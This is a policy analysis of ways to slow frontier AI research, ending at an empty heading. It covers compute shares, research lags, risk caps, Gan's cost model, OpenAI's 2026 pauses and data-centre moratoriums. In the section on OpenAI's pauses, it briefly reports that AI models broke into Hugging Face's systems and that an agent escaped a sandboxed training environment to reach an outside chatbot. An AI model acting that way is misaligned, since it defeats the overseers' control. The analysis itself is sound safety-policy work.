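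Minimum compute shares would let a little capability research continue. Gan assumes that a company left alone would use 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If at least 70% had to go to customers and 25% to safety research, capability research would fall to 5%, a tenth of its former share, and customers would get 56% more compute. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so cutting it to a tenth reduces the speed to about a third. The AI Futures Project expects some safety research to help capability as well and counts this as another 5% of compute, which would put research at a little under half its former speed.

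These percentages mean little if companies can disguise research as customer service. A company could pay an outside firm to run its model, collect the answers and send them back as training data. *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes barring companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* similarly distinguishes running a finished model to give outside users better answers from running it as one stage in training another model. To tell these apart, auditors have to track where the output goes.

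A regulator would also have trouble telling safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used those chips to make its models stronger would then be funding research that its competitors could use. But companies would be reluctant to use their best code in published experiments, so the experiments might teach less about their best models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, let companies keep some code secret, and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

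The lag restricts only AI systems that do AI research. Customers could use a new model at once, while the company's own researchers would have to wait nine months. How much this slows research depends on how fast models are improving. If the newest models made research 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and nine-month-old models made it 1.8 times as fast, the lag would reduce the speed by 10%. If those figures were 30 and 3, it would reduce the speed by 90%. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up research this much can accept the rule because they expect it to have very little effect.

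The risk cap would let companies go as fast as they liked if they could do so safely. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe, such as an irreversible AI takeover. A company could lower that estimate with better monitoring or a safer but less efficient design. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal system if governments can run it well. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. With compute shares, by contrast, every company faces the same percentages, and cheating is easier to prove.

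A monthly cap doesn't limit the total risk, either. If three companies each cause a 1% hazard every month for 18 months, cumulative risk reaches 0.54, which means a 42% chance of catastrophe. If the cap slowed them down so much that the same progress took 30 months, they could reach 0.9, or a 59% chance, without ever breaking the rule. The cap would have to become stricter as the period got longer. (Even 1% a month is a very high risk. US aviation rules, as the AI Futures Project points out, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.)

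By IFP's criteria, the lag looks best for a government that is unsure about the danger, because it has the smallest downside if automated research turns out to be unimportant. Minimum compute shares are good for diffusion but restrict harmless research as well as dangerous research. The risk cap targets the harm most directly but is also the easiest to misuse.

All four options would put the United States at a disadvantage if other countries ignored them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on American algorithms and on the output of American models for training. A purely domestic limit could therefore last about a year. An international agreement might last much longer, but it could also end with a larger overhang,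 because the companies would still own their chips and could switch them back to research if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson calls such compute "dry tinder", according to *Plan A*, a list of further work on the AI Futures Project's international proposal of the same name. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger but would also leave fewer chips for customers.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

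All of these rules have to work before anyone knows how dangerous the research is. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study this problem in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it cannot undo any step. People learn whether the technology is good or bad by scaling it up, which may do permanent harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

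The company is too willing to take risks, because it bears only part of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. Suppose each further step brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 3 if it is bad, and the company gets the full gain but bears only a third of the loss. If the chance that the technology is good is 60%, a step is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 to society but 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 to the company. The company would go ahead, whereas a regulator would wait until the chance reached 75%, leaving aside what anyone might learn from the step.

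Under an *adaptive speed limit*, the regulator calculates how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were in charge, given what it knows by then. The company may not exceed that level, but it may go as slowly as it likes. The limit rises after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company's preferences and way of learning. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, which the speed limit achieves. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. In the example, it would stop by itself if private tests lowered its estimate below 50%. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society, news that makes the company hold back would make society want to hold back too. So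 society does at least as well as it would under the regulator's plan.

They also prove, assuming a finite number of technology levels, that among rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to switch to a different rule later. This helps in practice because a legislature can't easily bind its successors. With a tax that rises as the company approaches the limit, for example, the regulator could later find that a different tax would do better.

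The result assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is never more cautious than society when both know the same things. It also assumes that the regulator can observe how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit, which for AI requires a reliable measure of capability. The model includes only one company. With a foreign rival, a regulator might have to choose between setting too loose a limit and losing control of the technology to someone else. The rule is also chosen to be best in the worst case, so it may not be best on average.

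The proof also does not show that a government should limit research and leave use alone. "Scaling up" in the model can mean developing a technology or deploying it, so the same reasoning could justify a limit on how many companies put an existing AI system in charge of their payrolls. The main lesson for research limits is that the numbers should change as evidence comes in. A permanent 70% share for customers would not change, whereas the AI Futures Project's proposal to adjust the shares in response to measured capability comes closer to following that lesson.

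### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI tried a voluntary version of such a limit twice in 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". At that point, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting for stricter security.

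Customers seem to have noticed very little. OpenAI's account describes no interruption of its services, and by 11 September the company had launched Astra, the model whose hacking ability had helped prompt the pause. It had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributes that to heavy use of Astra, which had left OpenAI short of compute. If anything, the closed subscriptions suggest that customers would have used more chips if some had been moved from research.

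OpenAI announced the second pause in late September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an AI agent had reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In October the company said it had resumed training, but without internet access. Existing services apparently continued during this pause too.

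Customers did have to wait for a new model. On 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (The Siasat Daily, *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*). So the delay was due to the model's behaviour and might have happened without any pause in training.

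The two pauses show that a company can stop much of its frontier training for a couple of weeks without cutting off its customers, but they don't show what would happen after a year. They also give little reason to expect that customers will get the compute freed from research. OpenAI used a vast amount of that compute to run AI agents that searched its own training environments for weaknesses. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. Under a voluntary pause, the company decides how to use its idle chips, and one obvious use is improving security so that research can resume.

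A pause at one company also does little to slow the industry. In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules. Customers who wanted a newer model could then switch to Anthropic, which would protect growth but also reward Anthropic for not pausing.

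### What a longer limit would cost

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a longer limit could speed up other technology for a while. On this view, the dangerous part of AI is a narrow set of systems that improve AI research, chip design and AI-related programming. Companies now put enormous resources into developing them. If regulators banned that work, some of the money, data and talent would move to biology or materials science. Millidge guesses that a company could make a model 10 to 100 times more capable in biology by training it for biology alone, with no more compute than a current frontier model uses. The companies would stay very rich, so they would also have less reason to cheat than under a complete ban.

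The figure of 10 to 100 is a guess, and it depends on skills not carrying over much from one subject to another. If general training turns out to be the best way to make a good biology model, banning it will hold biology back a lot. Biology models can be dangerous too. IFP cites research in which existing models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. Millidge accepts that a biology model could help people make dangerous viruses, but expects existing laws and institutions to cope with this better than with self-improving AI. Millidge also concedes that science would eventually advance less than it would with unrestricted AI, and that a narrow limit is much harder to enforce than a ban on large data centres. Inspectors would have to check what goes into every big training run, and companies would argue that exercises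 in AI research also teach a model biology.

Another argument that limiting frontier research would cost the economy little is that economies adapt slowly. Workers take years to retrain, firms are tied to contracts, and managers need time to reorganise work around a new tool. If the economy needs five to ten years to absorb one generation of AI, releasing the next one after three months adds disruption and hardly any benefit. In 2023, some people concluded from this that training compute should grow by no more than 58% a year, which means doubling every 18 months. Frontier training compute has been doubling about every five months. Under the proposed limit, GPT-4 would have come out in 2029, supposedly at no cost to the economy.

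The argument is weakest in assuming that the economy has to adapt to each model separately. A firm that adopts AI in 2026 can start with the newest model, just as some poor countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. Programmers can use a better coding model the day it comes out. The tripling of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 would be strange if customers needed years to find a use for each improvement. But productivity has not clearly risen so far, so firms may be paying for new models well before they get the full benefit. Slow adaptation probably reduces the economic loss from a one-year limit, though not to zero. It also makes the extra compute for customers less valuable, since firms that can't yet reorganise around AI won't gain much from more of it.

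Limiting frontier research costs the economy more the longer it lasts, because research also makes models cheaper and more capable. Suppose an insurer would pay $1 to have a model check a claim, but running the model costs $3. If research halves the running cost every year, the insurer will start using AI after about 19 months. A two-year freeze on that research would delay the start by two years. This loss would be easy to overlook because existing customers would keep using AI as before.

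*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, links training compute to the range of tasks that AI can perform, and that range to total output, savings and investment. If training compute strongly affects output, a freeze on training gives up growth that wider use of old models can't replace. Gan's estimates are less alarming, with even one fairly strict policy reducing the value customers get from five years of AI services by 13%.

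A government could reduce the loss by exempting work that only makes existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project's pause would in practice allow some of this work. But automated AI research consists largely of running models, so cheaper models would help the insurer but also add to the overhang by allowing more research once the limit ends.

So far, both sides have treated the spread of existing AI as a benefit. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue that society should adopt a powerful new technology slowly at first, because the harms become clear only over time. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff can't easily get them back if the model proves unreliable. The mistake is much harder to correct if thousands of firms have done the same than if only ten have. If they are right, a government that moved compute from research to customers as fast as possible could reduce the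 danger from frontier research but increase the danger from hasty adoption.

How much it matters that existing AI stays in use depends on the danger. If the main worry is that automated research will produce an AI nobody can control, accountants using a two-year-old model matter little. If the worry is fraud, job losses or unreliable software in hospitals, most of the harm comes from use, and a limit on research alone leaves it in place. A government worried about both would have to slow some uses as well, starting with the hardest to reverse. It would then give up part of the growth that limiting only research was meant to preserve.

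## Calculating what a limit on research costs customers

The 13% loss of AI services comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan. Gan models a regulator who promises that the danger from frontier AI will stay below a ceiling every month and that no step in AI's development will arrive more than a year late. The regulator must promise both before anyone knows how well safety research works. Keeping both promises takes compute away from customers, and Gan calculates the value of the services they lose. Depending on the rule and the assumptions, the loss ranges from under 1% to 43% of five years of services.

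### Compute, capability, safety and services

The model covers a period that Gan calls the takeoff, which starts with an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Without any limit on research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

Compute, *K*, doubles every six months throughout:

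*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ × 2^(*t* ÷ 6)

Here *t* is the number of months since the start. The company divides its compute between capability research (share *x*), safety research (share *s*) and customers (share *i*). At full speed the shares stay at 50%, 5% and 45%.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, at the speed

*Ḟ* = θ × √(*xK*) × 10^*F*

The constant θ is set so that the full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. Because of the square root, a company needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The last term represents AI's help with research, which is ten times as great with the final model as with the first. Progress therefore speeds up, and at full speed capability takes about 15 months to get halfway and three months to get the rest of the way.

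Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, at the rate

*Ṡ* = *a* × 0.086 × [½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 0.05)]

When safety research gets its usual 5% share of compute, half of what the company learns needs no dedicated compute and might come, for example, from studying models already in use. The unknown in the model is *a*, the productivity of safety research, which equals 1 at the value Gan fitted. With *a* at 1 and the share at 5%, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Putting every chip into safety research raises this to 21%, so twenty times the compute gives less than three times the learning.

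The hazard per month adds state risk (the first term in the brackets) to transition risk (the second):

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*)

Safety knowledge reduces both kinds in the same proportion. Gan assumes that each kind makes up half of the full-speed total and that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which at full speed is the last three months.

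Finally, the value customers get each month is

√(10^*F* × *i* × *K*)

Doubling their compute raises this value by 41%, and replacing the first model with the last one roughly triples it. Gan adds up the value over two or five years, discounts it at 3% a year, and compares the total with what customers would have received at full speed.

### The least that safety research has to achieve

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. Without any safety research, the state risk of the final model alone would be about 57 times that. Knowledge has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05, to reduce the risk enough. Even if all compute goes to safety research, knowledge grows by about 0.24 a month at the fitted productivity, so reaching that level takes at least 17 months.

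The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18-month takeoff plus the extra year. If the productivity of safety research were below 17/30 (about 57%) of its fitted value, no policy could keep both promises. Real plans need productivity above this minimum, because it assumes a company spends everything on safety, and such a company would never develop the final model.

### Repeating the old research path with an eighth of the compute

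A company can get fairly close to that minimum by studying safety first. Under a policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, the company stops capability research, stops serving customers, and spends all its compute on making its existing model safer. It then develops the same series of models it would have developed at full speed, up to a year later.

The second phase needs a much smaller share of compute, because the company kept adding chips while it waited. Suppose it starts with 100 units of compute and would have used 50 of them for capability research. A year later it has 400 units, so 50 is an eighth of the total. Six months after that, it needs the 100 units it would originally have used in month six, but it now has 800, so an eighth is still enough, as it is at every stage. In the model, research speed depends only on research compute and the AI that helps with the research. Both match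 the original path, so each milestone arrives exactly a year late. The other seven eighths can go to safety research or customers.

This works so well only because compute grows so fast. If compute doubled every year, the late company would need a quarter of its compute for capability research. If it doubled every two years, the company would need 35%. With no growth, the company would need half, as before.

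### What learning first costs

Gan calculates several versions of this policy, which differ in how long the company learns and how it uses the spare compute afterwards.

| | Spare compute to safety | Usual safety share | Cheapest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of learning first | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Safety share afterwards | 87.5% | 5% | 40.1% |
| Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
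| Risk of catastrophe at the fitted productivity | 2% | 9% | 8% |
| Loss of service value over five years | 13% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Loss of service value over two years | 100% | 51% | 52% |

In the first version, customers receive nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30. At full speed, they would have received only 13% of their five-year value by then. The policy does not affect the remaining 87%, which comes later, when models are better and compute is far more plentiful. The two-year figure is more relevant for a firm that needs AI this year.

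That version is also the safest. If safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as fitted, its risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with the fitted productivity. This comparison understates the difference, because less productive safety research would also make full speed more dangerous. At half the fitted productivity, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5%.

The version that takes the least from customers keeps the promises only if safety research is at least as productive as the fitted estimate. After 7.5 months of learning, the company gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. This version takes less from customers than the first because the regulator has already ruled out lower productivity. Anyone who can't rule that out has to use the first version, or accept a looser ceiling or a later deadline.

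Customers lose much less under a looser limit. With a limit of 0.50 a month, about ten times as high, the company needs to learn for only 3.7 months before returning to the usual safety share. Customers then lose 1% of five-year value and 13% of two-year value. But a hazard of 0.50 a month is enormous, so few people who fear losing control of AI would accept it.

### Six rules compared

Gan also compares six simpler rules, most of them versions of the AI Futures Project's options:

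- *Safety floor:* the company moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone.
- *Compute floors:* minimum shares for customers and safety research leave 7.7% of compute for capability research.
- *Pause with safety research:* capability research stops for 12 months from month 1.5, and its compute goes to safety.
- *Pause for customers:* all compute serves customers for 12 months from month 10.
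- *Risk ceiling:* the company slows down only as much as it must to stay below 0.0492 a month.
- *Lag:* capability research may use only models that are 21 months old.

Every rule except the safety floor delays some milestone by about 12 months. Gan doesn't publish customer losses for these rules, so the two columns of losses below and the end dates of the pauses come from putting each rule's settings into Gan's equation for services. The losses for the safety floor assume a safety share of 25%, which reproduces Gan's figure for that rule's risk.

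| Rule | Takeoff ends (month) | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year loss | Two-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 75% | none | none |
| Safety floor | 18 | 46% | 0.8% | 11% |
| Compute floors | 30 | 16% | 3.4% | 31% |
| Pause with safety research | 24 | 20% | 2.6% | 36% |
| Pause for customers | 26 | 63% | 2.5% | 24% |
| Risk ceiling | about 30 | 65% | about 2.3% | about 22% |
| Lag | about 30 | 68% | 3.9% | 36% |

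The safety floor removes the most risk relative to the value customers lose. It cuts risk by 29 percentage points, reduces five-year value by less than 1%, and doesn't slow capability. The compute floors and the pause with safety research remove nearly twice as much risk, but customers lose three or four times as much value. Customers lose the most value under the lag, which also improves safety the least, because it delays better models without moving any compute into safety research.

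The pause more than doubles customers' share of compute, which at first raises the value of their services by 49%. But between five and six months into the pause, customers become worse off than they would have been without it, because research at full speed would have given them much better models. This depends on Gan's assumption that models improve tenfold within 18 months. If progress were slower, customers would benefit from the extra compute for longer.

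The result for the risk ceiling is the most surprising. A company that slows down only when the ceiling forces it to leaves a risk of 65%, while the cheapest learn-first policy obeys the same ceiling and leaves a risk of 8%. In Gan's equations, the company that waits runs at full speed until about month 13, then spends more than a year at the limit with models that are already dangerous. A regulator who sets a ceiling should therefore also require safety research early, while the company is still well below the limit.

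### When safety research achieves little

Rules that fix the shares of compute also fix when new models arrive. If safety research makes less progress than expected, the models arrive on schedule but are more dangerous. Under a ceiling, the company has to wait until its models are safe enough. The ceiling in the table delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity of safety research, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. No government that fears a rival could keep to such a rule, and customers would wait years for better models.

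If safety research achieves nothing, some rules make a catastrophe more likely than it would be at full speed. The compute floors raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model without learning anything that would protect people. The safety floor's only effect is that customers lose compute.

The effect of a pause depends on when it starts. A 12-month pause starting at month 1.5 lowers the risk by 4.9 points even if safety research is useless, while one starting at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. During the early pause, the company waits with a fairly safe model and accumulates chips. This overhang lowers the risk because the company then passes through the most dangerous levels faster, which leaves less time for something to go wrong. Gan acknowledges that this assumes transition risk rises only in proportion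 to speed. If it rises faster than that, catching up after a pause adds danger.

Gan tests all six rules in ten versions of the model, with different assumptions about safety research and about danger after the takeoff. The compute floors lower the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranges from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74. One of the versions where the ceiling does badly assumes that a fifth of safety compute also makes models more capable, and many people think some safety research does this.

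A fixed split of 8% for capability research, 50% for safety and 42% for customers also lowers the risk in all ten versions. It delays milestones by at most 11.5 months, and customers lose at most 5.2% of five-year value and 45% of two-year value. For a regulator who knows little about safety research, this split seems a more sensible starting point than the learn-first plan that loses customers the least value.

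### Taking the compute from customers or from research

The safety floor requires little sacrifice, which raises the question of whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety. Gan compares the two in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), using almost the same model. Taking compute from customers makes their service worse at once but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for the research chips, which could serve them once the takeoff is over.

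The answer depends on how useful those chips would be to customers. If more than 63.5% of all compute can serve customers after the takeoff, taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Otherwise the reverse is true. A data centre built for training may be poorly suited to serving customers, so it isn't obvious which case is more realistic.

Compute taken from customers should go into safety research early. Gan's best plan of this kind starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and reduces that share to the usual 5% by the time capability is halfway. Capability research stays at 50% of compute throughout. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff, or 0.37% of five-year value. A constant safety share with the same loss to customers leaves the risk at 58%.

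Reducing the risk further requires customers to give up more. If they give up three times as much, the risk falls to 36%, and if they give up six times as much, it falls only to 30%. Slowing capability research as well lowers that 30% to between 15% and 21%. So a government could remove about a third of the risk without slowing AI, and customers would lose only a modest amount of services. To remove more than half of the risk this way, customers would have to give up about a third of the services they would have had during the takeoff. Moving compute to safety also doesn't give lawmakers extra time, which is one of the main reasons people want a slowdown.

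Actual spending suggests that research should give up more of the compute than in Gan's baseline. Anthropic's filing to sell shares, which Gan cites, implies that at most 27% of the company's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and at least 73% went to research, internal use and free users. In the model, once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, taking chips from research costs less than taking them from customers, however useful the chips would be to customers. But the filing doesn't show how much went to free users, so research's share could still be below 64%.

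### How much depends on the AI Futures Project's guesses

The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which also includes a guess that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a year-long pause at the start, during which compute doesn't grow, and calculates how productive safety research must be to reduce the risk that much. The 8.3% a month is therefore calculated from a guess rather than measured.

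A small change in the guess would matter a lot. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that strict rules would cut the risk to 60%, which is almost as reasonable as 40%, the same calculation would give a productivity of 3.6% a month. The main promise of the model would then be impossible to keep, because reaching the ceiling would take more than 31 months of the fastest possible learning and the deadline allows 30.

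Other changes matter less, or affect only some of the results:

| Changed assumption | Effect on learning first |
|---|---|
| The takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed | Five-year loss rises from 13% to 43% with spare compute in safety, and from 4.1% to 6.1% in the cheapest version |
| Half of safety knowledge stops applying as models improve | The lowest workable productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07 |
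| Safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve | The lowest workable productivity falls from 0.69 to 0.64 |
| Full speed carries a 5% risk instead of 75% | The lowest workable productivity stays at 0.69, if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion |

The figure in the first row is 43% because customers would then get nothing for four of the five years. The second row is perhaps the most worrying, because if half of what researchers learn about today's models doesn't apply to much stronger ones, even the version that puts all spare compute into safety fails at the fitted productivity.

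Rivals appear in the model only as the 12-month deadline. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, Gan finds that the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after two years of compliance. A limit that lasts that long would need a tighter deadline. Gan leaves competition between companies to another paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

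### From customer services to GDP

Gan counts services in full even if a catastrophe means that nobody receives them. Correcting for this makes the estimated loss from limiting research much smaller. About 97% of the five-year value at full speed comes after the takeoff, so if losing control ended all services, a 75% risk would leave customers with little more than a quarter of the value on average. The learn-first plan with the smallest loss would leave them with about 88%, after subtracting its 4.1% loss and accounting for its 8% risk. Even if full speed carried only a 5% risk, the two would be roughly equal. This comparison counts only five years of AI services, and someone who also counts people's lives would accept a much larger loss of services. It assumes that safety research works as well as the fitted model implies.

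Service value is an index, and Gan says it is neither revenue nor GDP. To roughly estimate the effect on GDP, suppose that AI services would otherwise have raised GDP by an average of 2% over the next two years, and that this gain shrinks in proportion to the index. A 52% loss of service value would then lower GDP by about 1% in each of those years, roughly as much as a mild recession does. The loss would be smaller if customers could switch to open models, which anyone can download and run.

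The index also depends on how quickly extra compute becomes less valuable to customers as they get more of it. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of compute and model quality combined. For the same percentage loss of services during the takeoff, the best constant split of compute leaves a risk of 58% under that assumption, 45% if value rises with the fourth root, and 65% if it rises in proportion. Some estimates of how customers respond to prices suggest that the value of extra compute falls even faster than the fourth root implies. If so, slowing research would sacrifice less value than rationing customers further.

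For growth, the weakest assumption is that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does. In the safest learn-first plan, the company keeps buying chips at that pace through 30 months without customers. Gan points out that companies buy most of their compute under multi-year contracts. These might cover the 7.5 months without customers in the cheapest plan, but investors would be unlikely to fund 30 months without revenue. If the company bought fewer chips, it would need more than an eighth of its compute to repeat the old research path, leaving less for safety and customers. The drop in chip purchases and construction would also lower GDP directly, which the model leaves out.

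## Restricting chips, data centres and electricity

Gan's plans all require someone to check what an AI company does with its chips. Counting the chips, or the buildings that hold them, is easier. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) used satellite images to track construction at more than a thousand US data centres, which nobody could do for research projects. Governments can therefore enforce limits on hardware and electricity more easily than limits on research. But hospitals, banks and households also depend on hardware and electricity, so the limits affect them too.

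### The proposed national moratorium

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data-centre construction across the United States until Congress passes AI safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance and reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Democratic Senator John Fetterman said the moratorium would hand China the lead in AI.

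The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have liquid cooling or very dense server racks, whatever they run. Most state pauses exempt sites already under construction, but the federal bill says construction may not "commence or proceed", so work would stop on the 58 gigawatts of data centres that Cleanview counts as under construction. The bill also bans upgrades at existing sites but does not specify whether replacing old chips with new ones counts as an upgrade.

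The halt would last until another law expressly ended it. That law would have to require government approval before AI products are released, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and stop data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. Researchers could make AI much safer without helping to meet most of these conditions. A later Congress could also end the halt early by changing the law, however dangerous AI was at the time.

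The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. At present that probably means every country, so Nvidia would lose most of its foreign customers as well as its American ones. The export ban would make it much harder to build the same data centres abroad.

The House version of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates from June. Its supporters include Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. On 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, McGovern and other members urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless someone reintroduces it. President Trump, who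 wants more data centres, would probably veto it.

### Pauses in the states

In July, New York became the first state to impose a pause when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026)). Towns can still issue their own permits, and the order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research (MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*). The research exemption covers university laboratories and an academic AI consortium, and probably wouldn't help a frontier company. In June, the legislature had passed a broader one-year pause with a threshold of 20 megawatts, and Hochul had until December to sign or veto it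 (WinBuzzer's *New York Lawmakers Pass Roadblock For New Data Centers* (2026)).

Texas matters more because it has the most planned capacity. Its environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed on 17 November, while its grid operator has approved no new large connections since August. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised another pause from 19 January. In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised one on her first day, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of about 18 months (KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026)). Maine's legislature passed a pause, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt a popular local project, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

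Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause on planned data centres. Voters also approved limits on data centres in 44 of 45 local ballots in November, by similar margins in Republican and Democratic counties (Morning Energy, *Election Aftershocks*, 2026).

Few of these politicians are trying to slow AI research. Most of the winning candidates for governor campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). If new rules make data centres pay these costs, the pauses will probably end, whether or not AI has become safer.

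### How far a ban would delay AI

Even long state pauses would remove little compute. Rystad Energy estimates that if the pauses continued into 2028, the United States would have 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. If compute fell in proportion, it would be 4% lower, a delay of about 16 days at the nine-month doubling time for new AI chips. Most of the missing capacity would be running a year later.

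The effect is small partly because many planned data centres would never have been built. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts for 2027 to 2030, but Rystad Energy expects them to finish only 121, of which only 16% still needs approval. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts faster building, with 62 gigawatts in 2028 alone, most of which developers haven't started. If that forecast is right, a long pause would remove more capacity.

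A national ban on new sites would do much more, though not immediately. Data centres take one to two years to build, and the largest take two to three, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If developers finished everything now under construction and then stopped, the country would have about 123 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029, 30% less than Rystad Energy forecasts. The delay would be about five months by then and would keep growing. The federal bill as written would leave only the 65 gigawatts already operating, and the delay by the same date would be about 13 months. Both delays could be longer, because the unbuilt data centres would have held the newest and fastest chips.

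In a discussion of the federal bill, one participant used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to explore a similar question. In the model, AI can do all of a company's coding by 2030 if compute keeps growing. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, that happens in 2039. If compute stops growing in 2029, the delay is only about a year. The second case is closer to a ban on new sites, which would have little effect before 2028. A ban that spares existing construction therefore costs less but loses most of the delay.

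Companies would also try to build elsewhere. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) predicts that large training clusters will move to remote sites with their own power, to federal land and to countries such as Canada, while inference will move to existing sites in or near cities. Training doesn't need to be close to customers, so a state pause may relocate the research that worries people without slowing it much.

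The timing of a halt also affects how much money it wastes. Morning Energy estimates that a one-year delay costs a developer less than $1 million per megawatt if construction hasn't started, but $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt if the chips have been delivered and the site can't operate. If a tenth of the capacity under construction already had its chips when the federal halt began, the owners would lose roughly $50 billion to $85 billion a year.

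These estimates seem about right. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values lost computing time at $2.40 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A megawatt can run about 700 H100s, including their servers and cooling, and renting that many for a year at that rate costs nearly $15 million. Phillips Robins, in *The Compute Coalition*, put the loss from a one-year delay lower, at about $5 million per megawatt over the life of a site, or more than 5% of the site's value.

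### Power bills and jobs

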